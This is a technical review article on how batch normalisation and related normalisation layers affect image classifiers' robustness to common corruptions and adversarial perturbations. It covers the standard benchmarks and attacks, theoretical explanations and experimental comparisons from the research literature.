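# Batch normalisation and robustness to corrupted and adversarial images

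## How batch normalisation works and how robustness is measured

Batch normalisation (BN) is a type of neural network layer, most common in image recognition. It shifts and rescales the numbers passing through one point of the network so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then applies a second shift and rescaling that the network learns. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the layer in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. Their image classifier, Inception, needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Adding BN cut this to 13.3 million steps, and further changes that BN made workable, such as a higher learning rate, cut it to 2.1 million. Why the layer helps so much is still disputed. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) reviewed the competing explanations in *Batch Normalization Increases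 Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* and expected no consensus soon.

A network is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Research on BN covers both ordinary image damage, such as noise or fog, and tiny alterations that an attacker computes to cause an error. BN affects robustness to both because its behaviour depends on statistics of the data that the network has processed.

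### The layer during training

Inside a convolutional network an image becomes a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that record how strongly one learned filter responds at each position. Training proceeds in batches of images. For a given channel, BN pools the activations from every position in every image of the batch. With 32 images and a grid of 56 by 56 that makes 100,352 values. Call them $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The layer computes their mean and variance,

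$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \mu)^2,$$

and then outputs

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \kappa}} + \beta,$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Batch normalisation (BN) uses four numbers per channel. The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, called the normalisation statistics, are measured from the data rather than trained. The scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$, called the affine parameters, are weights learned by gradient descent. Ioffe and Szegedy included them so that normalisation would not limit what the network can represent. If $\gamma$ equals the standard deviation and $\beta$ equals the mean, the layer returns its original input. Much of the later argument about BN and robustness is about which of these two pairs causes an effect.

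Because batch normalisation pools statistics across a batch, the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. This is tolerable and even useful during training, since the other images are chosen at random and so add mild noise that discourages overfitting.

### The layer at test time

In use, a classifier should give the same answer to the same picture whatever else happens to be in the queue. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore replaced the batch statistics, once training ends, with fixed estimates for the training data as a whole. In practice these are running statistics, averages that the software accumulates while training goes on. With $\mu_{\text{run}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ fixed, the layer reduces to a single linear map,

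$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \kappa}}\,x + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\,\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \kappa}}\right).$$

This formula multiplies each activation by one constant and adds another, and neither constant is computed from the test data. Before the scale and offset are applied, the result has zero mean and unit variance only if the test activations are distributed like the training activations.

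A small example shows what happens when they are not. Suppose a channel has $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, $\kappa$ is small enough to ignore, and the whole training set produces only four activations, 0, 0, 4 and 4. The stored mean is 2 and the stored variance is 4, so the layer subtracts 2 and divides by 2. Suppose also that fog in the test images changes these activations to 4, 4, 6 and 6.

| | Activations | Mean | Variance | Output with stored statistics | Output mean | Output variance |
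|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 2 | 4 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Foggy test images | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 5 | 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The next operation in many networks is a rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero. It zeroes two of the four activations on the training images but none on the foggy images, so the later layers receive a pattern that did not occur in training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, describe this as the failure of an assumption that all the later layers depend on. Normalising with the foggy images' own mean and variance would again give −1, −1, 1, 1, and they found that recomputing the statistics in this way reduces errors on corrupted images. Ioffe and Szegedy had already raised the possibility of recomputing them in their closing remarks,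 as future work on adapting networks to new kinds of data.

### Layer, group and instance normalisation

BN has several relatives. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, wrote them all with the same formula and showed that they differ in which activations share a mean and variance:

- Batch normalisation pools one channel across all images in the batch.
- Layer normalisation (LN) pools all the channels of a single image.
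- Instance normalisation (IN) pools one channel of a single image.
- Group normalisation (GN) splits the channels of a single image into groups and pools within each group. With one group it is the same as LN, and with one channel per group it is the same as IN.

The last three methods use only the current image. They run the same calculation in training and in use, and have no stored statistics to go out of date.

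Wu and He wanted an alternative to BN because it does badly with small batches, where a handful of images gives a poor estimate of the mean and variance. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet. With 32 images per processor, BN had the lowest error on clean images, at 23.6%, against 24.1% for GN, 25.3% for LN and 28.4% for IN. With two images per processor, BN's error rose to 34.7%, while GN's stayed at 24.1%.

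### Which vision models still use batch normalisation

Today, convolutional networks mostly use BN, while transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them through a mechanism called attention, mostly use LN. *IBNorm* (2025) proposes a new normalisation layer and compares it with BN on ResNet-18 and with LN on vision transformers, on the grounds that BN clearly outperforms LN on the first and LN clearly outperforms BN on the second. It gives no figures for the weaker layer in either case, so it does not show how large either gap is. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) calls LN the standard choice for large vision transformers trained for general use, and counts CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 among them.

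Some convolutional networks have also switched from BN to LN, including ConvNeXt, whose design borrows from transformers. *E-ConvNeXt* (2025), a lightweight variant, returned to BN because LN slowed the model down or required rearranging its data in memory. Some recent transformers have replaced LN as well. *ViT-5* (2026) replaces every LN layer with RMSNorm, which rescales activations without subtracting their mean, and reports a gain of 0.2% in ImageNet accuracy on a mid-sized model. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) uses no activation statistics. It instead passes each activation through a learned S-shaped curve, $\tanh(\alpha x)$, and reports equal or better results.

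These remarks and experiments come from research papers and don't measure which models are deployed, but they show where findings about BN apply most directly. The experiments that connect BN with robustness mostly used ResNets and VGG networks (an older convolutional family). A large transformer such as DINOv2 has no running statistics that could be inaccurate.

### Common corruptions and the mean corruption error

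Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the usual test of robustness to ordinary damage. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of the set. The types fall into four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
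- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The benchmark also includes one spare corruption per family for tuning and further experiments. A smaller edition, CIFAR-10-C, uses CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Under the rules, researchers should not train on the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen in training.

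Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scaled the scores by the errors of AlexNet, an older network. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images that a network gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c .$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is usually given as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, which means it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over corruptions. This differs from the share of ImageNet-C images it gets wrong, which is 60.8% (Schneider and colleagues report an accuracy of 39.2%).

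A network can improve its mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before taking the ratio. On this measure they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets, even though clean ImageNet error fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50. Since BN tends to raise clean accuracy, a lower mCE in a network with BN is weak evidence that BN itself makes the network more robust to corruption. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out that researchers have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, so small differences between scores from different sources mean little.

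### Adversarial examples and attacks

Corruption benchmarks measure average performance over damage that takes no account of the network. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. Following Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, take an image $x$ that a network classifies correctly. An adversarial example is another valid image $z$ that the network puts in a different class, subject to

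$$\lVert z - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how much an attacker may change an image. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it limits the change to each colour value. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, and it is meaningful only when both are stated.

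To find such images an attacker searches for a change that raises the network's loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to lower. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. It repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^t + a\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

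where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the true label and $a$ for the step size. The gradient gives, for every pixel value, the direction that increases the loss. PGD moves each value a fixed distance in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the budget whenever it strays outside. A single step that spends the whole budget at once is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM). "PGD-10" means ten steps.

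An attack that fails does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack overstates it. Croce and Hein identified two weaknesses in PGD. The first is its fixed step size, since a poor choice leaves the search stuck at a mediocre solution. The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes very confident. Computer arithmetic can then round the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. They demonstrated the second problem on one published defence by dividing all its class scores by a constant. PGD became much more effective, even though the division changes none of the network's decisions.

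Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the class scores. The third, FAB, also has full access to the network. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network's outputs, so vanishing gradients cannot mislead it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest attack possible. Claims about BN that have been tested only with PGD should therefore carry less weight than those that hold under AutoAttack.

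### Adversarial training

The most durable defence has been to train on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues expressed it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that increases the loss most for each training image. The outer part is ordinary training on the resulting images. In practice, PGD solves the inner problem again at each training step, which makes the method slow. The method also leaves considerable vulnerability. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under a strong gradient attack.

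This classical form uses adversarial images only. The hybrid form also uses the clean ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

and set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so that both kinds of image count equally. For a network with BN the hybrid form raises a question that the classical form does not: whether clean and adversarial images should share normalisation statistics, and whether they should share a scale and offset.

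### Robust and non-robust features

One influential explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that predict the label but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns.

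Their definitions assume two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have zero mean and unit variance over the data. It is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho .$$

It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

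$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma .$$

(This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the scale of a BN layer.) A *useful, non-robust feature* passes the first test with some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Whether a feature is robust also depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose a feature has an average $y \cdot f(x)$ of 0.3. If an attacker can always push its value by 0.1 in the wrong direction, the average falls to 0.2 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can push it by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class on average.

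In these terms, adversarial training discourages a network from relying on non-robust features, which an attacker can reverse. Benz and colleagues found lower robust accuracy in networks with BN, and they hypothesise that BN makes networks rely more on these features.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge limits to their framework. Its formal definition would admit some odd cases, such as a "non-robust feature" that combines a robust feature with a useless one, though they argue that their experiments rule these out as the explanation. They also allow that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and make no direct use of non-robust features. If such bugs are common, a drop in robust accuracy after adding BN does not by itself show that the network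 has come to rely on non-robust features.

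## What theory says about normalisation and sensitivity to small changes

### Folding the layer into the weights

Once training ends, a network with BN computes nothing that a network without it could not compute. In many convolutional networks a convolution with filter $w$ and bias $b$ feeds the BN layer, so the layer receives $x = w * u + b$, where $u$ is the output of the layer before. Put this into the test-time formula and write $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \kappa}$:

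$$y = \left(\frac{\gamma}{s}\,w\right) * u + \left(\beta + \frac{\gamma\,(b - \mu_{\text{run}})}{s}\right).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary convolution with a rescaled filter and a different bias. An engineer can make this substitution throughout the network and delete the BN layers. Apart from rounding, the new network has the same outputs, gradients and adversarial examples.

If BN uses fixed running statistics at test time, any vulnerability in the trained network must therefore lie in its weights. BN can contribute only by affecting which weights training produces, not by how it processes the attacked image. This argument does not cover BN layers that use batch statistics at test time, or layer, group and instance normalisation.

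A theory of how BN affects robustness therefore has to account for training. Most published results cover simpler cases, either networks with random weights or linear models.

### The gain of a channel

The slope of the test-time map is the channel's gain:

$$g = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \kappa}} .$$

If a channel's activations barely vary over the training data, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is small and the gain is large. The following example uses invented numbers. Four images, two from each class, pass through two channels with $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and negligible $\kappa$.

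| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, positive class | 1, 3 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| Activations, negative class | −1, −3 | −0.01, −0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 2.24 | 0.01 |
| Gain | 0.45 | 100 |
| First image after normalisation | 0.45 | 1 |
| First image after normalisation, if an attack lowers both activations by 0.02 | 0.44 | −1 |

Both channels predict the class perfectly. Suppose the next layer adds them and uses the sign of the sum to predict the class. On the raw activations, the attack lowers the first image's score from 1.01 to 0.97, which leaves the prediction correct. On the normalised activations, it lowers the score from 1.45 to −0.56, which makes the prediction wrong.

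A network without BN could also learn to multiply channel B by 100, but plain gradient descent would take a long time to learn this. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, and the effect of that change on the output is also proportional to the activation. For the first image, channel A's influence therefore grows 10,000 times faster than channel B's.

A large gain is dangerous only when an attack can move a channel much further than natural images do. A channel might be faint only because its filter has small weights. An attacker's changes to the pixels would then be equally faint in that channel, and BN would amplify the signal and the changes by the same factor. Even when BN amplifies a faint channel, the later layers need not rely on it, because training can shrink $\gamma$ or the weights that follow.

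### Lost distances

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, measured lower robustness in networks with BN and proposed lost information as the explanation. At the start of training, BN gives every channel the same mean and variance, which erases any information about the input that those values carried. Replacing one image in a batch also shifts the representations of the others, and each additional BN layer amplifies the shift. Galloway and colleagues argue that the network becomes worse at preserving relative distances between inputs, and therefore at distinguishing clear examples, which should have large margins, from ambiguous ones. They also argue that the learned scale and offset cannot restore the lost information.

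Their demonstration uses a two-dimensional version of the "adversarial spheres" dataset. The points lie on two concentric circles with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which circle a point belongs to. They sent two batches through a deep linear network with random weights. With BN, some points already overlapped at layer 2, and the classes had mixed by layer 14. Without BN, the classes stayed apart at any depth, although the activations became so small that they had to be magnified 100 times in the plot.

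This picture depends on batch statistics. Within one batch, a linear network with BN applies a single affine map, which turns concentric circles into concentric ellipses. The classes mix because the plot combines two batches with different statistics. With running statistics, every point goes through the same map and this source of mixing disappears. The demonstration therefore concerns the signal a network receives during training, and it is a conjecture that this makes the trained network vulnerable. Galloway and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network on the circles and tested it with random noise. It classified 94.83% of the noisy points correctly with BN and 96.06% without. This gap is small, and the test did not include adversarial perturbations.

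Benz and colleagues found lower robust accuracy with layer, group and instance normalisation too. Interference between images in a batch cannot be the cause in those cases, which is a further reason for caution.

After BN, the lengths of a network's internal representations cluster around a common value, so the representations lie close to the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Ghose, Gupta and colleagues exploit this geometry in *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks*, with an attack that changes the angle of a representation and needs no label. But the geometry alone does not establish that networks without BN are safer.

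### Tilted boundaries and input dimension

Another explanation concerns the angle of the decision boundary. In the illustration above, a classifier that uses only channel A has its boundary 1 unit from the first image, measured in raw activations. The classifier that adds the normalised channels has its boundary only 0.014 units away. This second classifier separates the four images just as well, but its boundary is tilted so that a tiny change in channel B crosses it.

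*A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, a post by a co-author of Galloway's paper, describes how such a tilt can arise without BN. A linear classifier can tilt its boundary sharply to fit a single noisy training point, which leaves it open to attack. L2 regularisation, also called weight decay, discourages the tilt by penalising large weights.

*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the tilting explanation of BN's vulnerability to Galloway and colleagues. The argument they work out in detail is about the size of the weights. The score of a linear classifier is

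$$w^\top x + b = \lVert w \rVert_2\, d(x),$$

where $d(x)$ is the signed distance from the input to the boundary. A classifier can lower its loss by increasing either factor. If $\lVert w \rVert_2$ is large, correctly classified points contribute almost nothing to the loss even when they lie close to the boundary, and training has little reason to move the boundary away. Weight decay keeps $\lVert w \rVert_2$ small, so that distance matters again.

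They used this argument against a 2018 conjecture by Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues that vulnerability grows with image size, as the square root of the number of input values, $d$. The reasoning for a linear score is that an $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\varepsilon$ changes the score by up to $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Standard random initialisation gives weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the sum grows like $\sqrt{d}$.

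Galloway and colleagues enlarged the MNIST images of handwritten digits from 28 pixels wide to 56, 84 and 112, and trained a linear model on each size. Without weight decay, accuracy under attack fell to a third of its 28-pixel value at 56 pixels and to a tenth at 84 pixels. With weight decay adjusted to the image size, it stayed between 96% and 100% of the 28-pixel value, with little loss on clean images. They conclude that high dimension alone does not cause vulnerability, and that BN had confounded the earlier experiments by making an analysis of untrained networks appear to hold after training. The experiment supports the conclusion about dimension for a linear model on digits that gain no detail when enlarged, but it does not isolate BN's effect on the boundary of a deep network.

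### Exploding gradients in random networks

The most exact mathematics on BN describes networks before training. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, studied fully connected networks with random weights in the limit of infinite width, where the activations follow a Gaussian distribution and their statistics obey equations from layer to layer. They proved that gradients grow exponentially as they travel backwards through the layers. For rectifier networks with large batches, the squared length of the gradient grows per layer by a factor of

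$$\frac{\pi}{\pi - 1} \approx 1.467 .$$

The gain explains this number. A rectifier passes gradients only where its input is positive, which halves their average square. It also reduces the variance of a standard Gaussian input from 1 to $(\pi-1)/2\pi \approx 0.341$. The next BN layer divides by the corresponding standard deviation, which multiplies the squared gradient by $1/0.341$. Together, these effects multiply the squared gradient by $0.5/0.341 \approx 1.467$ per layer, so the gradient itself grows about 14,000-fold over 50 layers. Changing the size of the initial weights does not help, because BN cancels the change. Yang and colleagues could reduce the growth by making the network more nearly linear or by using a much larger $\kappa$, which limits the gain.

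The mean-field analysis also proves that two similar batches become less alike with every layer, at an exponential rate. Galloway and colleagues illustrate the same effect with their circles, and describe their robustness measurements as consistent with this analysis.

The theory assumes random weights and no skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal around a layer, as in ResNets), and its gradients pass through batch statistics, whereas an attacker follows the gradient of a trained network with fixed statistics. Yang and colleagues found that after a single training step the weights had grown and the gradients had settled, although rectifier networks deeper than about 50 layers still failed to train on MNIST. The exponential growth of gradients also requires many BN layers in sequence, but Galloway and colleagues report that a single one is enough for severe vulnerability, so exploding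 gradients cannot be the whole cause.

### Uniform and maximum margins

Cao's group studied the end of training instead of the beginning, at the price of a much simpler model. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, analysed a linear classifier whose output goes through BN. Assume that the inputs have zero mean and the labels $y_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$. The normalised margin of training point $i$ is

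$$m_i = \frac{y_i\, w^\top x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} (w^\top x_j)^2}} .$$

Without BN, gradient descent on separable data approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point. Cao and colleagues proved that gradient descent with BN approaches a uniform-margin classifier, which gives every training point the same margin $m_i$.

The denominator forces the squares of the margins to average 1, so the average margin cannot exceed 1 and reaches 1 only when all the margins are equal. The logistic loss falls as margins grow, but by less and less. For any fixed positive $\gamma$, equal margins therefore give the lowest loss.

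In the illustration, the first two of the four images have activations (1, 0.01) and (3, 0.01). A classifier can give them equal scores only if it ignores channel A, so the uniform-margin classifier uses channel B alone, and its boundary lies 0.01 from every image. The maximum-margin classifier relies almost entirely on channel A, and its boundary lies about 1 from the nearest image.

The theorem guarantees this outcome only in the limit, and only if the initial weight vector and learning rate are small and a uniform margin exists for the data. Such a margin usually exists when there are more input dimensions than training points. The guaranteed speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the smallest to the largest variance in the data. This ratio is about 1 to 250,000 in the illustration, so practical training might stop long before the boundary reaches that position.

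Cao and colleagues extended the result to a linear convolutional network with one filter, where the margins also become equal across image patches. They built two datasets on which this improves accuracy, because the uniform-margin classifier amplifies weak but stable features relative to strong but unreliable ones, and they note that other datasets could be built to favour the maximum margin. "Stable" here means consistent across the data, not resistant to an attacker. A weak feature that always indicates the right class helps on clean images but may still be easy to reverse, like a non-robust feature. This connection is an inference, since the theorems do not cover adversarial attacks.

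*Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) reaches the more favourable conclusion that batch normalisation increases the margin between the decision boundary and the training samples, because variation in the statistics from batch to batch shifts the boundary during training. Cao's analysis excludes this noise because it uses the whole training set at every step. It remains an open question which of the two effects dominates in a deep network trained on small batches.

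*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses the uniform margin to help explain attacks. Its own theory covers logistic regression and two-layer linear networks without BN. In one example, a classifier separates birds from insects by wing length and the presence of a beak. Wing length varies widely but overlaps between the groups, while the presence of a beak varies little within a group and distinguishes the animals that wing length can't. Gradient descent learns the high-variance feature quickly, but the time it needs to learn the low-variance feature grows with the ratio of the two variances. The loss can therefore be close to zero long before the decision boundary reaches a safe position.

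Low variance alone does not determine whether a feature is robust, because the gap between the classes also matters. A beak varies little within each group but can separate the groups widely. In the earlier illustration, fast learning of channel B did the damage because that low-variance channel barely separates its classes.

Haldar and colleagues predicted that very long training on clean images would improve robustness. In their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, it did for convolutional networks without BN but not for networks with BN. They interpret the difference as an effect of the uniform margin but prove no theorem about it.

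The measurements need independent confirmation. Their CIFAR-10 network kept about 60% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 without any adversarial training. They cite 0% as the usual figure for clean training and 47% for an adversarially trained network. However, they attacked only with PGD, which Croce and Hein saw fail on extremely confident networks. Thousands of passes over the data with a loss near zero can make a network that confident, so part of the apparent gain, and of the contrast with BN, may come from PGD failing.

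### The dispute over why the layer helps training

If BN affects robustness through training, the reason it helps training ought to matter. Ioffe and Szegedy thought BN helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", the drift in a layer's inputs while the layers before it are still learning. Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that reducing this drift does not help, and that BN instead smooths the loss landscape. The loss then changes more gradually as the weights change, which they argued makes gradient steps more reliable. Benz and colleagues cite later work that rejects this argument and defends the original explanation.

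The smoothing account also seems to conflict with exploding gradients. Yang and colleagues point out that Santurkar's analysis adds one BN layer to an ordinary network at one moment in training, whereas theirs covers networks with many. Galloway and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, arguing that BN smooths the loss in relatively shallow networks but that very deep networks with BN fail to train. Smoothness in the weights does not imply robustness, because an attacker changes the image rather than the weights, and a loss that varies gently with the weights can still vary steeply with the pixels.

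Benz and colleagues argue that better optimisation, whatever its cause, should let a network learn more useful features and so classify clean images more accurately, with adversarial vulnerability as a side effect. But better optimisation could strengthen robust and non-robust features equally, so the shift towards non-robust features that they hypothesise needs a further explanation. One candidate is BN's gain, which is largest for channels whose activations vary little across natural images. However, none of these theories proves that such channels account for most of the benefit a deep network gets from BN.

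## Networks trained with and without normalisation compared

The simplest way to measure BN's effect on robustness is to train the same network with and without BN, on clean images only, and attack both versions. Galloway and colleagues made this comparison, and Benz and colleagues also tested instance, layer and group normalisation.

### Adversarial attacks and random noise

Galloway and colleagues ran most of their tests on VGG networks. VGG was developed independently of BN, so removing BN from it is a fairer test than removing it from ResNets, which were designed around it. They trained an eight-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and, in a separate test, added Gaussian noise to the images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

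| | Clean | Noise | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, without BN | 92.6 | 83.6 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| SVHN, with BN | 94.5 | 78.1 | 10 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, without BN | 87.9 | 79 | 52.9 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10, with BN | 88.7 | 73 | 35.7 | 59.7 |

BN raised clean accuracy by one or two points and lowered accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack by 17 points on both datasets. These gaps are many times larger than the variation between training runs. BN also lowered accuracy by 15 points under the same attack on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of test images for the same ten classes, so overfitting to a familiar test set does not explain the gaps.

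BN also lets engineers train deeper networks at higher learning rates, and either change might have made up for the lost robustness. To test this, Galloway and colleagues trained for longer and gave the networks with BN a learning rate ten times higher. The eight-layer network was still only 40.6% accurate under attack with BN, compared with 55.6% without it. At 13 layers the figures were 28.5% and 40.3%. Networks of 16 and 19 layers trained successfully only with BN, and their accuracy under attack was about 29% and 30%. Going from 8 to 13 layers without BN lowered accuracy under attack by about 15 percentage points, as did adding BN to the eight-layer network.

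The gap was smaller in a wide ResNet. The comparison network used Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights that lets a ResNet train with little normalisation. Its accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack was 20.3%, compared with 14.9% for the standard version, but under the $\ell_2$ attack the figures were only 9.4% and 8.3%. The Fixup network still contained one BN layer, so this experiment measures the effect of reducing BN rather than removing it entirely.

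For ImageNet, Galloway and colleagues took pretrained VGG networks of four depths from a public library and counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. BN lowered this accuracy by 8.5 to 11 points under PGD. Under random noise, BN made almost no difference at 11 and 13 layers and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points at 16 and 19. The loss of robustness to noise seen on small images therefore did not appear in these larger networks. Architecture also mattered about as much as BN. DenseNet-121, which uses BN, had 34.8% accuracy under attack, higher than three of the four VGG networks without BN.

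### Weight decay in place of batch normalisation

The clearest single result comes from a small fully connected network on MNIST with BN on only one of its two hidden layers, where BN reduced robustness without improving clean accuracy. Clean accuracy was 97.9% with BN and 98.0% without. Under an iterative attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, accuracy was 22.9% with BN and 66.7% without.

Galloway and colleagues then tested whether weight decay could replace BN. They repeated the experiment on digits enlarged to 56 pixels wide, with and without each method.

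| | Clean, no weight decay | Attacked, no weight decay | Clean, weight decay | Attacked, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without BN | 98.2 | 53.2 | 97.6 | 87.9 |
| With BN | 98.2 | 8.6 | 96.2 | 66.2 |

Replacing BN with weight decay lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points and raised accuracy under attack from 8.6% to 87.9%. Weight decay also helped the network with BN, and narrowed the gap between the two networks from 45 points to 22. Ioffe and Szegedy had advised engineers to reduce weight decay when they add BN. This experiment suggests that both changes can make a network less robust. However, the experiment is narrow, because Galloway and colleagues took the strength of the weight decay from an earlier experiment with a linear model and did not tune it again for either network.

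### Other normalisation layers and the trade-off with accuracy

Benz and colleagues trained seven networks both without normalisation and with each of four types of normalisation layer. The next table shows five of these networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25.

| | None | BN | Instance | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.5 / 30.4 | 70.5 / 16.8 | 63.1 / 14.3 | 68.4 / 19.7 | 69.0 / 19.8 |
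| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.6 / 28.0 | 76.5 / 19.5 | 68.0 / 13.7 | 71.1 / 17.4 | 74.7 / 20.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.2 / 29.2 | 95.6 / 9.2 | 93.4 / 10.8 | 90.4 / 7.2 | 92.6 / 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.9 / 34.0 | 93.7 / 28.6 | 90.7 / 13.4 | 92.5 / 28.9 | 92.8 / 26.7 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 95.8 / 62.2 | 96.4 / 52.9 | 96.6 / 47.4 | 96.2 / 59.6 | 96.2 / 59.5 |

Robust accuracy fell in all 28 comparisons, by between under 3 points for layer normalisation on SVHN and 23 points for group normalisation on CIFAR-10. Instance normalisation was usually the worst.

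A simple trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy cannot explain all of these results. BN seems to fit the trade-off that researchers often describe, since it raised clean accuracy in all seven networks. But in six of the 28 comparisons, four with instance normalisation and two with layer normalisation, clean accuracy fell along with robustness. With instance normalisation, ResNet-50 on ImageNet lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy and more than 14 points of robust accuracy. The trade-off also doesn't explain the MNIST result, where clean accuracy hardly changed.

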